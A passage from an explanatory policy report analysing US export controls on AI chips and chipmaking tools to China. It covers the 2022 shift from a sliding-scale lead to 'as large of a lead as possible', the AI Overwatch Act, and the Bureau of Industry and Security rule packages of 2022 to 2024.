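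So far the policy has not produced much dependence. A government determined to build its own industry can turn down the products meant to keep it dependent, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200 chips under license and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

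Many members of Congress disliked the policy from the start. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act less than two weeks after Trump's announcement about the H200. His draft would require the government to notify Congress before any AI chip at least as capable as the H20 could be sold to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying that it would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

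An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from last year's defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. House and Senate leaders agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act in this year's defence bill, and on December 3, 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it. According to Faisal, the negotiated version would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

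The bill limits the president's discretion but does not clearly reject the goal of a relative lead. It still allows H200 sales if Congress does not object. The temporary ban on Blackwell also resembles a sliding scale, because Blackwell may be a generation or more behind Nvidia's best chips by the time the ban expires. Congress and the president at that time would determine whether the United States releases those chips.

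### From chips to tools

The case for selling slightly outdated AI chips does not easily apply to the machines that make them, because a machine can keep producing new chips, while a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and becomes less competitive every year.

A mistake about selling tools to China is harder to correct than one about selling chips, because China can keep making chips with the tools after sales stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States sells China 100,000 AI chips a year for three years and then stops. China has 300,000 chips. If the United States instead sells enough tools each year to add capacity for 100,000 chips a year, China will have made 600,000 chips by the end of the third year and can go on making 300,000 a year. This assumes that the tools start work at once and that China has everything else it needs.

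A buyer can also use a tool to make more advanced chips than it was designed for. Manufacturing experts told GAO that equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18-micron chips could make chips of 0.18 to 0.13 microns if skillfully adjusted. In 2001 a tool for 0.25-micron chips was two generations behind the frontier, but a fab that used it to make 0.18-micron chips was only one behind. Officials who want a real gap of two generations therefore have to restrict older tools too, and guess how skilled the buyer's engineers will become.

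In one way, tools make buyers more dependent on suppliers than chips do, because tools need spare parts and expert maintenance. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV lithography machines running without ASML's technicians. A supplier could therefore reduce the value of machines it had already sold by withdrawing its staff. Threatening to do so only works if suppliers act together. American companies have stopped servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies still have staff on site.

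The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips is also a reason to be stricter about chipmaking tools. Lutnick planned for China to keep buying American chips, but every tool that helps a Chinese fab make a competing chip gives China less reason to do so. McGuire similarly argues that export controls can deny China an advanced chip only as long as China cannot make it. The administration seemed to accept this in principle. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, published the same month it reversed course on the H20, called for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

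A sliding scale for tools is easiest to defend where China can already get an equivalent machine. Once Chinese companies could supply comparable etching machines, refusing to sell American ones gave up revenue and denied China little. The sliding scale is hardest to defend for immersion lithography, which Chinese toolmakers cannot yet match. China has used machines that were well behind the frontier to make chips much closer to it, and still has those machines.

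## What changed in September 2022, and why?

Jake Sullivan announced the end of the sliding scale in four sentences of a speech on September 16, 2022, at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. He set a new goal for the US lead in advanced chips but did not explain how the government would pursue it, and he did not mention chipmaking equipment.

### What Sullivan said

Most of the speech concerned industrial policy. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan described a strategy of investing in research and industry, attracting scientists and engineers, protecting American technology, and working with allies. He discussed export controls as part of protecting technology. He said the United States had to "revisit the longstanding premise" that a relative advantage over competitors was enough in certain key technologies. The country had used a sliding scale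 to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but he said this approach no longer suited the strategic environment. He argued that some technologies were so foundational that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Sullivan gave advanced logic and memory chips as examples of foundational technologies but did not list them all. In *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) interpret the goal as covering all three fields that Sullivan had called especially important: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. His words support a narrower reading, since he applied the goal only to "certain technologies" and his only examples were chips. He did not define "advanced", say how to measure a lead, or say when the controls might end. He also did not say whether the government should keep a tool from all of China or only from particular fabs.

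He did not mention equipment, but Biden's team had begun work on equipment controls before Biden took office, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The restrictions on AI chips extended that plan. Several of the planners came from a Georgetown University think tank or from a commission on AI that Congress had set up. They included Tarun Chhabra, who became the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and McGuire, who later testified for tighter controls and so was defending a policy he had helped to design.

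Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so the speech announced a decision made months earlier. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were going slowly, and Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, then its most powerful AI chip. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises had made the controls more urgent but had not caused them. Also in August, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H100 to China. Rules on chips and equipment followed in October.

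### Why a larger lead?

Sullivan's main reason was that a few technologies are "force multipliers", meaning that progress in them speeds up progress in many others. Better chips help engineers design weapons, train AI systems and discover drugs. He guessed that 80% of America's success would depend on 20% of technologies. This explains why chips deserve more protection than most products, but not why a lead of two generations is too small.

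For that, Sullivan relied on the claim that the United States faced a competitor that was determined to overtake it and would spend almost without limit to do so. Chhabra gave a historical version of the argument in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said the United States and its allies never set out to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War. That idea became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it. If China is such a rival now, the old reason for tolerating a small lead has gone. A more dangerous rival makes a lead more valuable, but not every extra generation is necessarily worth what it takes to gain.

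Artificial intelligence was a larger part of the reasoning than Sullivan's speech suggests. He mentioned it only briefly, as one of several computing technologies. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that even before ChatGPT's release, officials were convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that computing power was the key to it. Sullivan was speaking years later, but Chhabra also remembers language models as a big focus in 2022. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the easiest case to explain at the time was that advanced chips go into computers that model nuclear weapons. This was true, he said, but such uses were too small for export controls to affect much.

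Sullivan's other reason was the effect of controls on Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off much of Russia's access to technology. Sullivan said that Russia had to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that, besides preventing sales, export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces.

The controls on Russia were a poor guide to what would happen in China. They were only about seven months old. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, saw some effect but acknowledged a think-tank report that found it too early to judge. China also has a large chip industry, which Russia lacks. Nor can the experience with Russia have inspired the China policy, because the planning for China came first.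 Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why, if the United States was planning such controls on China, it shouldn't impose them on Russia too.

### Chhabra's account of what to restrict

Two weeks after the speech, Chhabra gave some of the detail that Sullivan had left out. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a public conversation, he said that the United States should concentrate on technologies that are hard to copy and take years of engineering experience to build. He saw no point in restricting something that China could quickly reproduce or buy from another country.

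Chhabra called chipmaking tools some of the most exquisite machinery in existence and said they would be slow and expensive for China to copy. He said the United States had to "extend absolute advantage" in such technologies, by which he meant a lead with no fixed size. Whether China could buy similar tools elsewhere would depend on the allies that make them.

He was also worried about what he called "technology acceleration". An American investor who backs a Chinese chip company may bring expertise in running and expanding it, and may encourage other investors to follow. Export controls on machines don't prevent this, so the administration was considering limits on investment too.

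Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, called Sullivan's speech "transformational" in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022). Since the 1990s, he said, the United States and its allies had mostly restricted goods with an identifiable link to weapons. A 2018 law required officials to look beyond those goods, but Congress did not define this broader idea of national security. In Wolf's view, nobody had defined it for China until Sullivan spoke. The United States would now restrict products with overwhelmingly commercial uses because a modern military also depends on them.

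*The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) is more critical, arguing that the new goal nearly erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips. That overstates the change, since ordinary fabs already needed licenses for advanced tools, though they usually got them.

### The two goals after six years

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how much the results of the goals can differ. Suppose a buyer starts two generations behind the technological frontier, which advances one generation every two years. After six years, the frontier has moved three generations.

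Suppose the seller's technology advances three generations. Under a sliding scale, the seller raises the export limit by three generations as well, and the buyer is still two behind. If the limit is frozen instead, the seller never offers anything better than it did at the start, and whether the buyer keeps up depends on how quickly it improves its own technology.

| Seller's policy | Buyer's own progress | Gap after six years |
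|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale | None needed | 2 generations |
| Frozen limit | None | 5 generations |
| Frozen limit | One generation every three years | 3 generations |
| Frozen limit | One generation every two years | 2 generations |

If the buyer makes no progress on its own, it ends up five generations behind, the original two plus the three that the frontier has gained. If it gains a generation every three years, it ends up three behind. If it keeps pace with the frontier, the gap is no larger under the frozen limit than under the sliding scale, and the seller has lost six years of sales.

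Analysts at the time expected something like a frozen limit. Shortly after the speech, Rhodium Group's *Running Target* predicted that the White House would try to hold China at 14nm, a node SMIC had already reached, while internationally agreed controls aimed at 5nm and below. But a government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to slow the buyer's own progress as well as to refuse to sell it better tools. If the buyer in the example took six years instead of three to gain one generation, the gap would be four generations rather than three.

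The new goal therefore concerns components and know-how as well as finished machines. A Chinese company building its own etching tool needs precision parts and people who understand how such tools work. Restricting these matters less under a sliding scale, because Chinese fabs will eventually be able to buy the foreign tool. Under the new goal, every part that helps a Chinese toolmaker can shorten the lead. Estevez told CNAS in October 2022 that the new rules covered parts for making tools, to keep China from copying the machines it could no longer buy. The rules also stopped Americans from helping to run advanced production lines, for example by calibrating equipment.

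Faster American progress also matters more under the new goal, because a breakthrough widens the gap when the export limit is frozen. Under the sliding scale, a breakthrough would also raise the limit, so the gap would stay the same. If the frontier in the example advanced four generations instead of three in six years, a buyer gaining one generation every three years would be four behind. The subsidies that took up much of Sullivan's speech could therefore widen the lead in a way they could not under the old policy.

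### The best chip and the number of chips

Counting generations measures only the best chip a country can make. A country can also lead in how many advanced chips it makes, and it can be behind on the first measure but ahead on the second. Suppose each generation of chip has twice the computing power of the one before. Country X is one generation behind the frontier and makes 100,000 chips a year, while Country Y is two generations behind and makes a million. Country Y's chips are worse, but together they have five times the computing power of Country X's.

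Sullivan's speech was about chip generations, but his argument about AI depends heavily on the number of chips. A speaker at CFR's *Media Briefing Future US Chip Controls Global Tech Race* explained that developers need very large quantities of chips to build leading AI systems. By 2026, Sullivan was describing the goal to The Wire China as a significant lead in computing power. A Chinese fab that produced a handful of excellent chips would reduce the American lead in quality but barely affect the lead in computing power. In 2022, when SMIC was reportedly making chips below 10nm, Rhodium Group noted that making prototypes with DUV machines was very different from making advanced chips at scale.

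Having more chips does not fully make up for having weaker ones. In the example, Country Y needs four of its chips to match one frontier chip. Estevez pointed out in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that Chinese developers have to link more of their weaker chips together, which is more complicated, uses more power and costs more. He counts both kinds of lead as benefits of restricting equipment. According to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026), he said these controls had impaired China's "ability to scale or even produce cutting-edge" chips.

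The two kinds of lead call for different restrictions on tools. Withholding the few machines that the next generation requires may be enough to stop China from making a better chip. To stop it from making more of the chips it can already make, the United States also has to restrict additional copies of machines that Chinese fabs already own. These include fairly ordinary etching and deposition tools, because a fab needs more of them to expand. A control that comes too late to keep China from reaching a node can still limit how much it produces at that node.

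### How large is large enough?

Officials who want a two-generation lead can stop adding restrictions once the country has one, but those who want the largest possible lead can always find a reason to add more, such as an earlier restriction that was less effective than they hoped. Michael Froman, a former US trade representative whom Klumpp and Hensing quote, warned that without clear rules the controls risked "endless expansion". Klumpp and Hensing defend the goal of the largest possible lead overall, but they accept that it can't be combined with narrow targeting.

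Estevez has given two different answers about when the controls should end. In October 2022 he told CNAS that his review of China policy would be finished "when the Chinese change their behavior". In 2026 he told The Wire China that a control is no longer needed once China can make something as good, which China could do without changing its behaviour. The later test is more practical, and it makes each control temporary. Estevez said that this was also the view of Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, who had called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

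Lifting controls once China reaches parity limits how long they last but not how many there are. While China still cannot make a good chipmaking tool, a government seeking the largest lead also has a reason to restrict the tool's parts, and then perhaps the machines that make those parts. Wolf described the October 2022 rules as working back in the same way from weapons to computers, then to chips, and then to the equipment that makes them.

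When The Wire China asked Sullivan how the largest possible lead could fit with "small yard, high fence", he answered that the controls covered only a small yard, and pointed out that China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and electronics. "Small yard" concerns how many technologies to restrict, and the largest possible lead concerns how far ahead to stay in each, so the two are compatible in this sense. But restricting even a few final products, such as advanced chips, can require restricting many inputs. Triolo treats the two phrases as names for a single doctrine, whereas Klumpp and Hensing think that "as large of a lead as possible" describes the Biden policy better. They are probably right about chipmaking equipment, since the range of restricted technologies kept growing after 2022.

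Officials did consider some downsides. Estevez told The Wire China that before a major control, his staff asked whether it would work, whether they could enforce it, what it would do to industry, whether they needed allies and how China might retaliate. Those questions were sensible, but they did not establish how much harm to industry would be too much. In 2022 he had told CNAS that "we do not balance trade with national security".

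### Is it containment?

The new goal makes Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" harder to rebut, because a country that tries to stay as far ahead as possible in a technology used throughout the economy will hold back its rival's economy as well as its military. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether officials had weighed this, since the damage to China's economy might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez replied that they could consider it but national security would come first. He added that the rules affected only the most advanced chips and still let China make chips for car airbags.

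Klumpp and Hensing report the political scientist Thomas Christensen's argument that Beijing has less reason to behave well if it concludes that the United States will restrict China's access to technology whatever China does. Christensen thinks that Washington could lose its ability to threaten a cutoff during a crisis. Such a threat works only if some trade remains to cut off and China can avoid the penalty by holding back.

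Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that officials had considered the risk of retaliation beforehand and kept the controls narrow to avoid a spiral of escalation. He told The Wire China that the small yard was partly a signal to Beijing that the United States could do more but was choosing not to. China's early response was mild. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, a step Sullivan considered manageable.

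China's mild response is weak evidence that Beijing accepted the controls as restrained. Klumpp and Hensing think China held back because its economy was struggling, and Rhodium Group had already pointed to China's heavy dependence on foreign technology. Washington did not consistently signal restraint either. Sullivan had introduced the new goal by praising controls meant to weaken an enemy at war.

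Klumpp and Hensing offer a better defence, arguing that the United States had little leverage to lose. China was trying to end its dependence on American technology long before 2022, and they doubt that the threat of a cutoff would stop it from attacking Taiwan. If so, it is safer to deny China the technology in advance. They still want Washington to say openly that it could lift some restrictions if China's conduct changed for good, which would preserve some incentive for restraint.

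### What if allies do not join?

The largest possible lead depends on foreign suppliers more than a relative lead does. When a tool has more than one source, the most permissive supplier determines how advanced a version the buyer can get. In the six-year example, if the United States freezes its exports but an ally that makes equivalent tools keeps to a sliding scale, the buyer will still be only two generations behind, and the ally's companies will get the sales.

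Chhabra accepted this at Brookings and said he had spoken to an important ally about the subject at 6:30 that morning. Two scholars who spoke after him were less confident. Melanie Sisson thought Washington was asking South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to take sides against a country that bought huge quantities of their electronics. Sarah Kreps said American subsidies were hurting the same allies whose help the policy needed, citing tax credits that excluded South Korean electric cars.

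The administration went ahead without an agreement. Estevez told CNAS that the allies wanted to see the United States accept some losses first, and he called the October rules a "down payment". He argued there was time to negotiate, because the rules covered about 11 American tools that had no foreign competitors yet. Dutch and Japanese companies could develop substitutes, but he expected a deal before they did.

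In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to adopt controls of their own. Estevez now says the negotiations brought allied rules close to American ones, but The Wire China describes a wider gap. The three governments disagreed about which Chinese companies to restrict, which tools to withhold, and whether their citizens could service machines already in China. The American rules were stricter on each point.

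## How did the rules of 2022 to 2024 combine countrywide and fab-specific limits?

The Biden administration pursued the largest possible lead in chipmaking through three packages of rules, issued in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Each package restricted some tools for every buyer in China and other goods only for fabs that make advanced-node chips. Officials added to the countrywide list each time, but in December 2024 they also removed seven kinds of tool from it and restricted those only for certain fabs.

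### October 2022: a few tools for all of China, everything for advanced fabs

The first package, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created control-list entry 3B090 for machines that deposit thin layers on a wafer, such as those that electroplate cobalt. Any sale of these machines to China needed a license, which the Bureau would normally refuse. These were the roughly 11 tools that Estevez said had no foreign competitors yet. The entry did not cover immersion DUV lithography.

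The limits on advanced fabs were much wider, covering every American item, down to spare parts and chemicals. If the seller did not know how advanced a fab was, it needed a license only for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. For advanced fabs in China that belonged to American or allied companies, the Bureau promised to review license applications case by case instead of refusing them as usual.

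The same package restricted supplies to Chinese toolmakers. A seller needed a license for any American item that would help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, even ordinary equipment covered by 3B991. An older Chinese fab could therefore buy a finished American etching machine without a license, but a seller needed one to supply American parts to a Chinese company building a similar machine. This fits the goal of the largest possible lead, which depends on slowing Chinese toolmakers as well as fabs.

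The package also restricted "US persons", a term that covers American companies, and American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. The law already let the government control Americans' support for foreign nuclear weapons and missiles. The Bureau gave notice that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to such support, even when nobody could tell where the chips would go. From October 12, 2022, Americans needed a license to ship equipment to an advanced fab, arrange a shipment or service a machine there, even if the machine was foreign-made and outside US jurisdiction. For example, an American engineer employed by a Japanese toolmaker could no longer repair its machines at an advanced Chinese fab without a license. For the types of tool in 3B090, the license requirement applied at every fab in China.

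### Which chips count as advanced

The fab-specific limits depend on the thresholds that separate advanced chips from older ones. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the threshold for DRAM but not those for other types of chips.

| Type of chip | Advanced in October 2022 if it had | Advanced in December 2024 if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14nm or less | The same |
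| NAND | 128 layers or more | The same |
| DRAM | A half-pitch of 18nm or less | A memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |

Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. A chip with them counts as advanced whatever its node, so a company cannot escape the rule by calling its process 22nm. Because node names no longer correspond to any measurement, the regulation refers sellers to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap to determine which processes count as 16/14nm.

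The 2022 and 2024 rules both set the threshold for NAND at 128 layers, though McGuire gave it as 144 in testimony in November 2025. The difference affects fabs that make 128-layer chips, which the rules treat as advanced but which would fall below a 144-layer threshold.

The original test for DRAM used half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating lines on a chip. It was easy to get around because a fab can fit more memory into the same area without shrinking half-pitch. A fab that stayed at 19nm and stacked eight layers of DRAM could offer eight times the memory in the same area and still count as an older fab. Companies also stack DRAM to make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them busy. The new tests measure the size of a memory cell and the amount of memory in a given area. The Bureau said it wanted to prevent future workarounds without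 changing what the controls covered at the time.

The new definition was also flawed, because it set the density limit in gigabits while an explanatory note measured memory in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. The Bureau soon changed the thresholds again. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), it raised the cell-size limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, so that each test also covered less advanced chips. It also extended the definition to any DRAM chip with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link stacked layers.

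The limits for logic and NAND stayed the same and the limit for DRAM tightened. Under a sliding scale, all of these limits would have loosened as the best fabs advanced. In this respect, the rules closely match the goal of the largest possible lead.

### October 2023: more tools, softer reviews

In the second package, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to 43 public comments on the first. It abolished 3B090, moved its tools into the existing entries 3B001 and 3B002, and added other types of tools. The countrywide list now included certain machines for etching, heating and cleaning wafers, and some immersion DUV lithography machines. The Bureau had already extended the first package to Macau in January 2023, in case buyers there passed equipment on to the mainland. It now required licenses for shipments of the listed tools to any country under a US arms embargo.

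The Bureau tightened some of the controls in response to comments. The 2022 entry on cobalt covered machines that use an electric current to plate the metal onto a wafer. One commenter pointed out that a fab could get the same result with a chemical process that needs no current, and the Bureau added machines that use that process.

Many others complained that the United States was acting alone. They warned that foreign companies would "design out" American parts to avoid the rules, which would hurt American suppliers without denying China anything. The Bureau answered that it could not wait for an international agreement, but it began to give more weight to what a tool was for and whether the buyer could replace it with a foreign one. It also gave American and allied toolmakers a temporary exemption so they could keep using some Chinese parts suppliers while they looked for others.

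The softer policy made the countrywide controls less strict than they look. The license requirement covers all of China, but the presumption of denial depends largely on the fab. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to refuse almost every application to sell a listed tool to a Chinese company. Under the revised policy, as the Bureau later clarified it, officials consider an application case by case if the fab makes only older chips and no other end-use or Entity List restriction applies.

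The rules for immersion lithography were even more complicated. A foreign-made machine normally falls outside US jurisdiction if American parts make up only a small share of its value. For the less advanced immersion machines on the list, the Bureau reduced that share to zero, so a single American part brought a machine under US jurisdiction. This applied only to machines that would make advanced logic chips, and only if the exporting country did not control such machines itself. Japan had added immersion lithography to its own list in July 2023, so ASML was the main company affected. Although these machines were on the countrywide list, the new limit on foreign suppliers was in effect fab-specific.

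The Bureau also relaxed the limits on US persons. One commenter had observed that no ally placed similar restrictions on its own citizens. The revision made it easier for Americans to work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, such as the Japanese toolmaker in the earlier example. Those companies had to choose less often between their American staff and their Chinese customers.

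### December 2024: sorting tools by how ordinary they are

In the third package, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept a tool on the countrywide list in 3B001 if fabs used it only for advanced-node chips or if its maker had designed it specifically for them. A new entry, 3B993, covers tools that make advanced production possible but also have legitimate uses in older fabs. Another new entry, 3B994, covers tools that can support advanced production and have similar uses elsewhere. The Bureau concluded that the tools in both new entries "do not warrant nationwide license requirements".

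It moved seven kinds of tool from 3B001 to 3B993: one for etching, two for depositing insulating films, one for heating wafers, two for cleaning them, and the less advanced immersion DUV machines. It also added to 3B993 about ten kinds of tool that had not been on the countrywide list. Several of these improve what a fab can do with older lithography machines. To print very fine patterns with DUV light, a fab has to expose the same layer several times, and each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the last, so 3B993 includes instruments that measure this alignment. It also includes add-ons that let a DUV machine process more wafers. 3B994 is shorter and covers certain ion implanters and optical instruments that measure the three-dimensional shape of a transistor.

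In some cases the Bureau divided a single type of machine between the two lists according to its performance:

| Type of machine | Restricted for all of China | Restricted only for certain fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint lithography, which stamps patterns onto a wafer | Aligns layers to within 1.5nm | Aligns layers to between 1.5 and 4nm |
| Deposition of insulators for DRAM | Coats holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide | Coats holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide |
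| Plasma etching | Switches gases in under 300 milliseconds and has at least 20 heating zones | Switches gases in under 500 milliseconds and has at least 10 heating zones |

(Some of these entries have further conditions.)

The next table shows how the rules apply to a machine shipped from the United States, assuming the seller knows what the fab makes. The Bureau attached the label "Footnote 5" to certain companies on the Entity List because they make advanced-node chips or might be able to.

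| American machine | Footnote 5 company | Unlisted advanced fab | Unlisted older fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide tool in 3B001 | License | License, normally refused | License, considered case by case |
| Tool in 3B993 or 3B994 | License | License, normally refused | No license |
| Ordinary tool in 3B991 | License | License, normally refused | No license |

The last two rows are the same. American companies already needed a license to send anything to an advanced fab, so the main change for them was that they could now sell the seven transferred tools to older fabs without one. The new entries restricted other suppliers more, because they listed the foreign-made tools that Washington most wanted to keep from Footnote 5 companies. They also extended the limits on Chinese toolmakers by requiring a license to send them controlled American items for developing their own 3B993 or 3B994 tools.

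The Bureau created an exemption that let listed fabs keep buying some equipment if they were not making advanced chips, though only one company qualified at first. Its suppliers could sell it ordinary tools if they notified the Bureau 45 days before shipping, reported each installation and confirmed every year that the fab was not using the equipment for advanced chips. The exemption excluded everything in 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994.

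Because so much now depended on the fab, the Bureau published eight new warning signs for sellers. One is a customer whose senior engineers also work for a listed company. Another is an older fab that orders equipment designed for advanced chips, which suggests that it plans to make them. The order itself is therefore grounds for suspicion, so the case-by-case policy for countrywide tools is less generous than it sounds. The Bureau also changed its approach to fabs that had divided their production between neighbouring buildings. It had treated each building as a separate facility, but now, if a bridge or tunnel joined an older building to an advanced one, the seller had to treat both as advanced unless the Bureau advised otherwise.

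The package matched the limits on US persons to the revised tool list. Apart from the exceptions made in 2023, US persons still needed a license to help an advanced fab with any equipment, but at older fabs they needed one only for tools controlled countrywide. A US person could therefore service a foreign-made 3B993 machine without a license at an older fab but not at an advanced one.

### Foreign-made tools

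The December 2024 package also greatly extended US jurisdiction over tools made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign equipment that was made with American technology or contained chips made with it. The Bureau claimed jurisdiction over both kinds. Because nearly every chip factory in the world uses some American machinery, it told sellers to presume that any tool containing a chip was covered. One new rule required an American license to send foreign-made versions of the countrywide tools to any buyer in China. Another required a license for a wider range of tools, including those in 3B993, if they were going to a Footnote 5 company. The Bureau exempted most exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, on the grounds that those governments could control the equipment themselves.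 The exemption did not cover exports by Chinese-owned companies in those countries. South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list, although countries left off it could avoid some of the requirements by adopting equivalent controls. According to the Bureau's slides, *Updates Semiconductor Controls*, the rule for Footnote 5 companies later also covered unlisted facilities in China that make advanced logic or DRAM.

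The exemptions left the main foreign suppliers under their own governments' rules. ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two largest toolmakers outside the United States, are based in exempt countries. For them, the new jurisdiction was mostly a threat, since Washington could apply it in full by taking a country off the exemption list.

### The ban Washington did not choose

The Bureau of Industry and Security could have chosen a much simpler design, requiring a license for nearly all chipmaking equipment sent to China and refusing most applications. Sellers would then not have had to investigate their customers. The commenter who had warned about resale within China asked for much stricter controls, but the Bureau thought its existing license requirements covered such transfers.

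The actual rules and a near-total ban differ little in how they limit American equipment for a fab known to be advanced, because the actual rules already restrict everything for such a fab. They differ over older fabs. Under the actual rules, an older fab can buy American tools from 3B993 and then decide to make more advanced chips. It will need licenses for further American equipment and parts, but it keeps the machines it has. A near-total ban would have stopped it from getting those machines and made it harder for a Chinese company to hide an advanced production line behind an older one.

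A near-total ban would have fit poorly with the small yard. It would have covered machines for making 90nm chips as well as 7nm ones, including those at fabs that make ordinary parts for cars and appliances. The Bureau said its controls aimed to affect advanced-node production without significantly harming commercial supply chains, which such a ban could not have done. Under the rules the Bureau chose, equipment sales to older fabs continued on a large scale.

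The rules are therefore a compromise between two goals. The goal of the largest possible lead explains the fixed thresholds, the complete cutoff of advanced fabs and the limits on Chinese toolmakers, while the goal of a small yard explains why older fabs can still buy most equipment.

The two ideas conflict most over immersion lithography. Chinese toolmakers have no equivalent machine, so maximizing the US lead would mean keeping every immersion machine out of China. But older fabs also use the less advanced models, which a small-yard policy would let them keep buying. In December 2024 the Bureau took the small-yard approach to those models, restricting them by fab even though China had no substitute. This conceded less than it seems to, because the US government had never claimed the power to stop most foreign-made machines from reaching older fabs.

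### Did the yard stay small?

By most counts the yard grew. The countrywide list began with about 11 tools. The Bureau lengthened the list in 2023, then in December 2024 added at least eight more kinds of tool and moved seven to 3B993. The new fab-specific entries contained roughly a dozen kinds that had never been on the countrywide list. The territory covered also expanded from mainland China to include Macau, and then all countries under a US arms embargo.

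The Bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List alongside the December 2024 package and modified 14 existing Chinese entries, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Most of those added were in China, but Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) notes that some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The additions included toolmakers and other suppliers as well as fabs.

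The controls also spread to products related to chipmaking. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China, with a threshold low enough to cover every such chip then in production. It also added controls on software that helps fabs print finer patterns with DUV machines. The bureau clarified that a company on the Entity List needs a license to renew the digital key for controlled software it already has, so a listed fab could lose the use of software it bought lawfully years before.

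The Bureau's forecasts suggest a much smaller yard. It expected the whole October 2022 package to bring in about 1,700 extra license applications a year, around 80 from the rules on chipmaking and most of the rest from those on advanced chips and computers. It expected the December 2024 package to add 75. But these forecasts are weak evidence, because few companies apply for a license they expect the government to refuse, and a complete ban might produce no applications at all.

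Critics of the slogan disagree about whether the growth was a mistake. Klumpp and Hensing accept it as a consequence of seeking the largest possible lead, while Triolo blames it partly on the unsettled meaning of "advanced". The history of the DRAM threshold supports Triolo's explanation, since the Bureau replaced its definition and soon had to revise the new one. But that explanation doesn't fit the logic threshold, which stayed the same throughout while the list of tools grew.

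A more convincing explanation is that each package closed gaps in the one before. Chinese companies bought foreign tools when they could not get American ones, so Washington extended its jurisdiction. Fabs could increase memory density without shrinking their chips, so it changed its definition of advanced memory. Better measuring instruments helped fabs get more out of older lithography, so it restricted those too. Each step was reasonable for a government that wanted its existing limits to work, and Washington could take all of them without deciding to enlarge the "yard" of restricted technologies.

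The stated purpose also became broader. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote mostly about weapons, surveillance and the computers used to design nuclear arms, though it also objected to China's ability to make its own advanced chips. By December 2024 it put much more weight on Beijing's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which it treated as a danger in itself. This purpose is harder to limit, because almost any tool, part or engineer could help China build such an industry.

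Sullivan's defence that the controls cover only a narrow slice of technology is true of trade as a whole. It is also true, though less clearly, of chipmaking equipment, since most machines could still go to older fabs without a license. But this defence concerns the scope of the controls at a given moment, so it does not answer the charge that they kept expanding. The best evidence that officials could also narrow the controls is that they removed seven kinds of tool from the countrywide list in December 2024, but they moved all seven straight to another list.

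## Has the lead over Chinese chipmakers grown since 2022?

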